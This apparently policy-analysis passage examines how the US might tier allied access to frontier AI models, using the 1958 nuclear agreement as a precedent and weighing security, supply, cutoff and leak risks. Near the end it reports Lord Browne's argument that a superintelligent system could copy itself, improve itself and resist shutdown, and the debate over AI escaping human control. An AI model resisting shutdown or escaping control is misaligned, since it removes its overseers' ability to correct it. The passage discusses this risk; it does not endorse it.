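The first test most closely resembles the substantial progress test of 1958. Britain might pass on a generous reading. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern, describes Google DeepMind as the only leading Western frontier lab outside the United States. But Alphabet, Google's American parent, owns DeepMind, so the British government has no frontier model to offer in exchange. If the test required a model under national control, none of the three would pass.

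All three countries could probably meet a security standard, though none would do so automatically. The chip rule of January 2025 put them all in its most trusted group. In his interview, Leicht gave Australia, Britain and Japan as examples of countries American officials might readily accept as secure. He did not mention France, but it has protected its own nuclear secrets for decades.

Britain has more experience with early testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that Britain was one of only a few countries initially able to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos model. That experience does not prove that its testing is secure. A RUSI study, described in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, found that the risks of giving outside evaluators access to models were poorly mapped and that protections lacked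 adequate standards. The two governments would have to agree on a security standard before anyone could be assessed against it.

Japan does best on supply. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) names it among allies that control key inputs to AI and have advanced systems. France's best offer may be energy, since Belfield lists it among the countries with cheap, plentiful industrial power. France could not claim the Dutch company ASML as a contribution unless the European Union negotiated as a bloc. Giambertoni adds that the value of Europe's AI assets depends partly on whether funding goes to general-purpose or specialised models.

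Britain's skills are useful to the Americans, but they could do without them more easily than they could do without Japanese equipment. The White House was willing to delay AISI's tests in September, and it did not mention losing British help when it gave its reasons publicly. So Britain, the only ally to pass the 1958 test, could rank last of the three under a supply test.

American policy in 2026 leaned towards the supply test. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), republished from Axios, says the administration now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. Washington has also been choosing recipients one organisation at a time. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites sources who said the government was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. A White House official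 denied that it approves private companies' releases. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the rules for joining the government's "trusted partner" programme as unclear even to American companies.

The best design would probably use different tests for different kinds of access, as Congress did in 1958. A security standard suits early testing and locked local copies of models, where theft is the main danger. Places in the working groups could go to allies whose specialists have something to contribute. Countries that supply chips or electricity could receive reserved compute. An ally would not have to build a frontier model to meet any of these tests. At first, the agreement could exclude training methods and all weights except those in the locked local copies.

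### What could go wrong

If entry depended on having a frontier model, excluded governments would conclude that building one might earn them better treatment, as Britain's experience seemed to show in 1958. The cost would deter most of them. Leicht estimates that a group of allies would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million advanced Nvidia chips. He thinks waiting six months would add at least $100 billion. The allies would also need American coding tools, at least at first, and Washington could withhold both the tools and the chips.

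A security test removes the reward for building a rival project, but countries that are left out could still have a motive to build one. Leicht expects countries on good terms with Washington, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, to be reluctant to join such a project. An agreement that admitted those three would therefore weaken any project the excluded countries started. American officials may see that as an advantage, though it would not improve relations with the excluded countries.

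Excluded allies might use Chinese open-weight models, which ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges good enough for most business work. The think tank also advises middle powers to plan how they would leave any supplier. Washington has considered responding with a loyalty condition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft letter in which the State Department would tell 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. That condition might work on governments that need American protection, but de Gaulle refused Polaris partly because of the conditions attached.

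It would be better to keep ordinary commercial use outside the tiers, so that an ally refused early access can still buy the released model. The American computer embargo of the 1960s is some evidence for this approach, because it left most French customers free to buy American computers. But the embargo still helped bring about Plan Calcul, so a narrow restriction would reduce resentment without removing it.

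The inner tier could also leak. Belfield calls Klaus Fuchs the figure who haunts this debate, but points out that several Americans also spied on the Manhattan Project. AI has already had one related dispute. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to the South Korean company SK Telecom had helped to prompt the June order's ban on nearly every foreigner. The administration reportedly alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China.

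The draft could limit the damage by requiring Washington to suspend only the organisation or country it suspects. Early testing can take place on the company's own servers, where staff can record what testers do and cut off their access. These precautions protect weights fairly well, but testers who learn a training method will still know it after they lose access, which is a good reason to leave such methods out of the agreement. Excluding allies would not solve the problem, since American companies have had trouble protecting their own models.

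The hardest failure to prevent is the supplier changing its mind. The September request to keep models from AISI lasted only weeks, and The Straits Times took its withdrawal as a sign of a softer American stance. In 2025, according to Brookings, Washington imposed a licence requirement on sales of one Nvidia chip to China and later reversed it. Both reversals loosened restrictions, but a government that changes policy this quickly could tighten them just as fast. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

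The best reply to the risk of a cutoff combines three protections. A law would make restrictions slower to impose, and a copy of the model on local servers would keep hospitals running through a short dispute. American companies with data centres in Britain would also have money at stake if Washington cut the country off. But Anthropic had a strong interest in keeping its models on sale in June, and getting the controls lifted still took eighteen days. The local copy is the most dependable protection because it would work without anyone's help during a dispute, though it would quickly become outdated. Even with such an agreement, an ally would be unwise to build an essential service that depends on a single American model.

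### Arguments for a different approach

Some people would admit many more countries from the start, because software flaws cross borders and a country that joins late has to accept rules that others wrote. Eisenhower likewise asked Congress for authority to share with all of NATO because he did not want the other allies to feel left out. Chatham House suggests that middle powers coordinate, and thinks the alarm over Mythos has given them a rare chance to do so.

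Zelikow and colleagues reply that universal controls have a poor record, citing the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Their circles are a reasonable compromise, combining open scientific exchange with a small group for the dangerous experiments. Wide membership makes most sense for warnings and test results, which lose little value when more countries have them, and less sense for unrepaired flaws in a power grid, which any additional recipient could leak.

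Another objection is that nobody should have a privileged tier. Leicht predicts a world of selective access but does not welcome it. He fears that countries with the best AI would become much richer and safer than the rest, and the gap could cause migration and conflict. He would rather reduce the need for restrictions by strengthening defences, preventing companies from copying one another's models and building many more data centres. Zelikow and his co-authors raise the practical problem that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and enough of them have to believe their work makes more than one country safer.

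A defender of tiers could answer that the United States already ranks its allies without telling them how. With a published test, a government would at least know what it had to do to move up. But written rankings tend to last, as the substantial progress test has, so it would be worth including a review every few years, which the nuclear agreement had until 2024.

Others would prefer national or allied capability to a better contract with Washington. Leicht describes how the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea could fund a frontier developer together. He does not expect it to happen and still prefers cooperation with the United States, but he concedes that only a frontier model of their own would give allies certainty. Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* says that the sudden loss of Mythos showed how a foreign government can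 withdraw a model "without recourse", but that competing with the superpowers in every area is unrealistic.

Many of these writers therefore recommend getting more out of models that others have built. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern propose that Britain and Canada jointly test and buy AI systems, and later admit partners in Europe and Asia. They think models close to the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses. That is plausible for farming or shipbuilding, where it takes years to change how people work. It is much less reassuring in cybersecurity, because an attacker with the best model may find flaws that a defender with the second best has missed.

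A last group wants to stop AI from advancing. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for an international agreement, probably led by the United States and China, to halt progress in AI capabilities until people can build superintelligence safely. It compares this to rivals joining forces against a common enemy, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Germany. It distinguishes a halt from non-proliferation, which keeps a technology from some countries while others go on developing it.

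Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere. He points out that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being shut down, and argues that a superintelligent system could do all three. On his view, sovereignty over AI means keeping people in control of it, so a guaranteed supply of ever more powerful American models would make Britain less sovereign.

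If MIRI and Browne are right about the danger, allies should not help one another build more capable models, and the 1958 agreement is a poor precedent because it helped two countries improve their weapons. Under a halt, there would be no reason to share training methods or new frontier models. Some of the draft would still be useful, because MIRI's plan relies on export controls and on monitoring who makes and uses chips. The suppliers would therefore need to work together closely, and Japan and the Netherlands would matter more than Britain.

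The two sides disagree about how likely superintelligence is to escape human control and whether the United States and China could agree to a halt. In his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". MIRI admits that the threat may not yet look clear enough to unite rivals but expects it to become clearer. Zelikow and his co-authors note that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement, and only after their worst confrontation. An allied agreement could come much sooner and give governments some practice in checking models and tracking chips. Supporters of a halt could fairly reply that it would also give those governments a reason to continue AI development.
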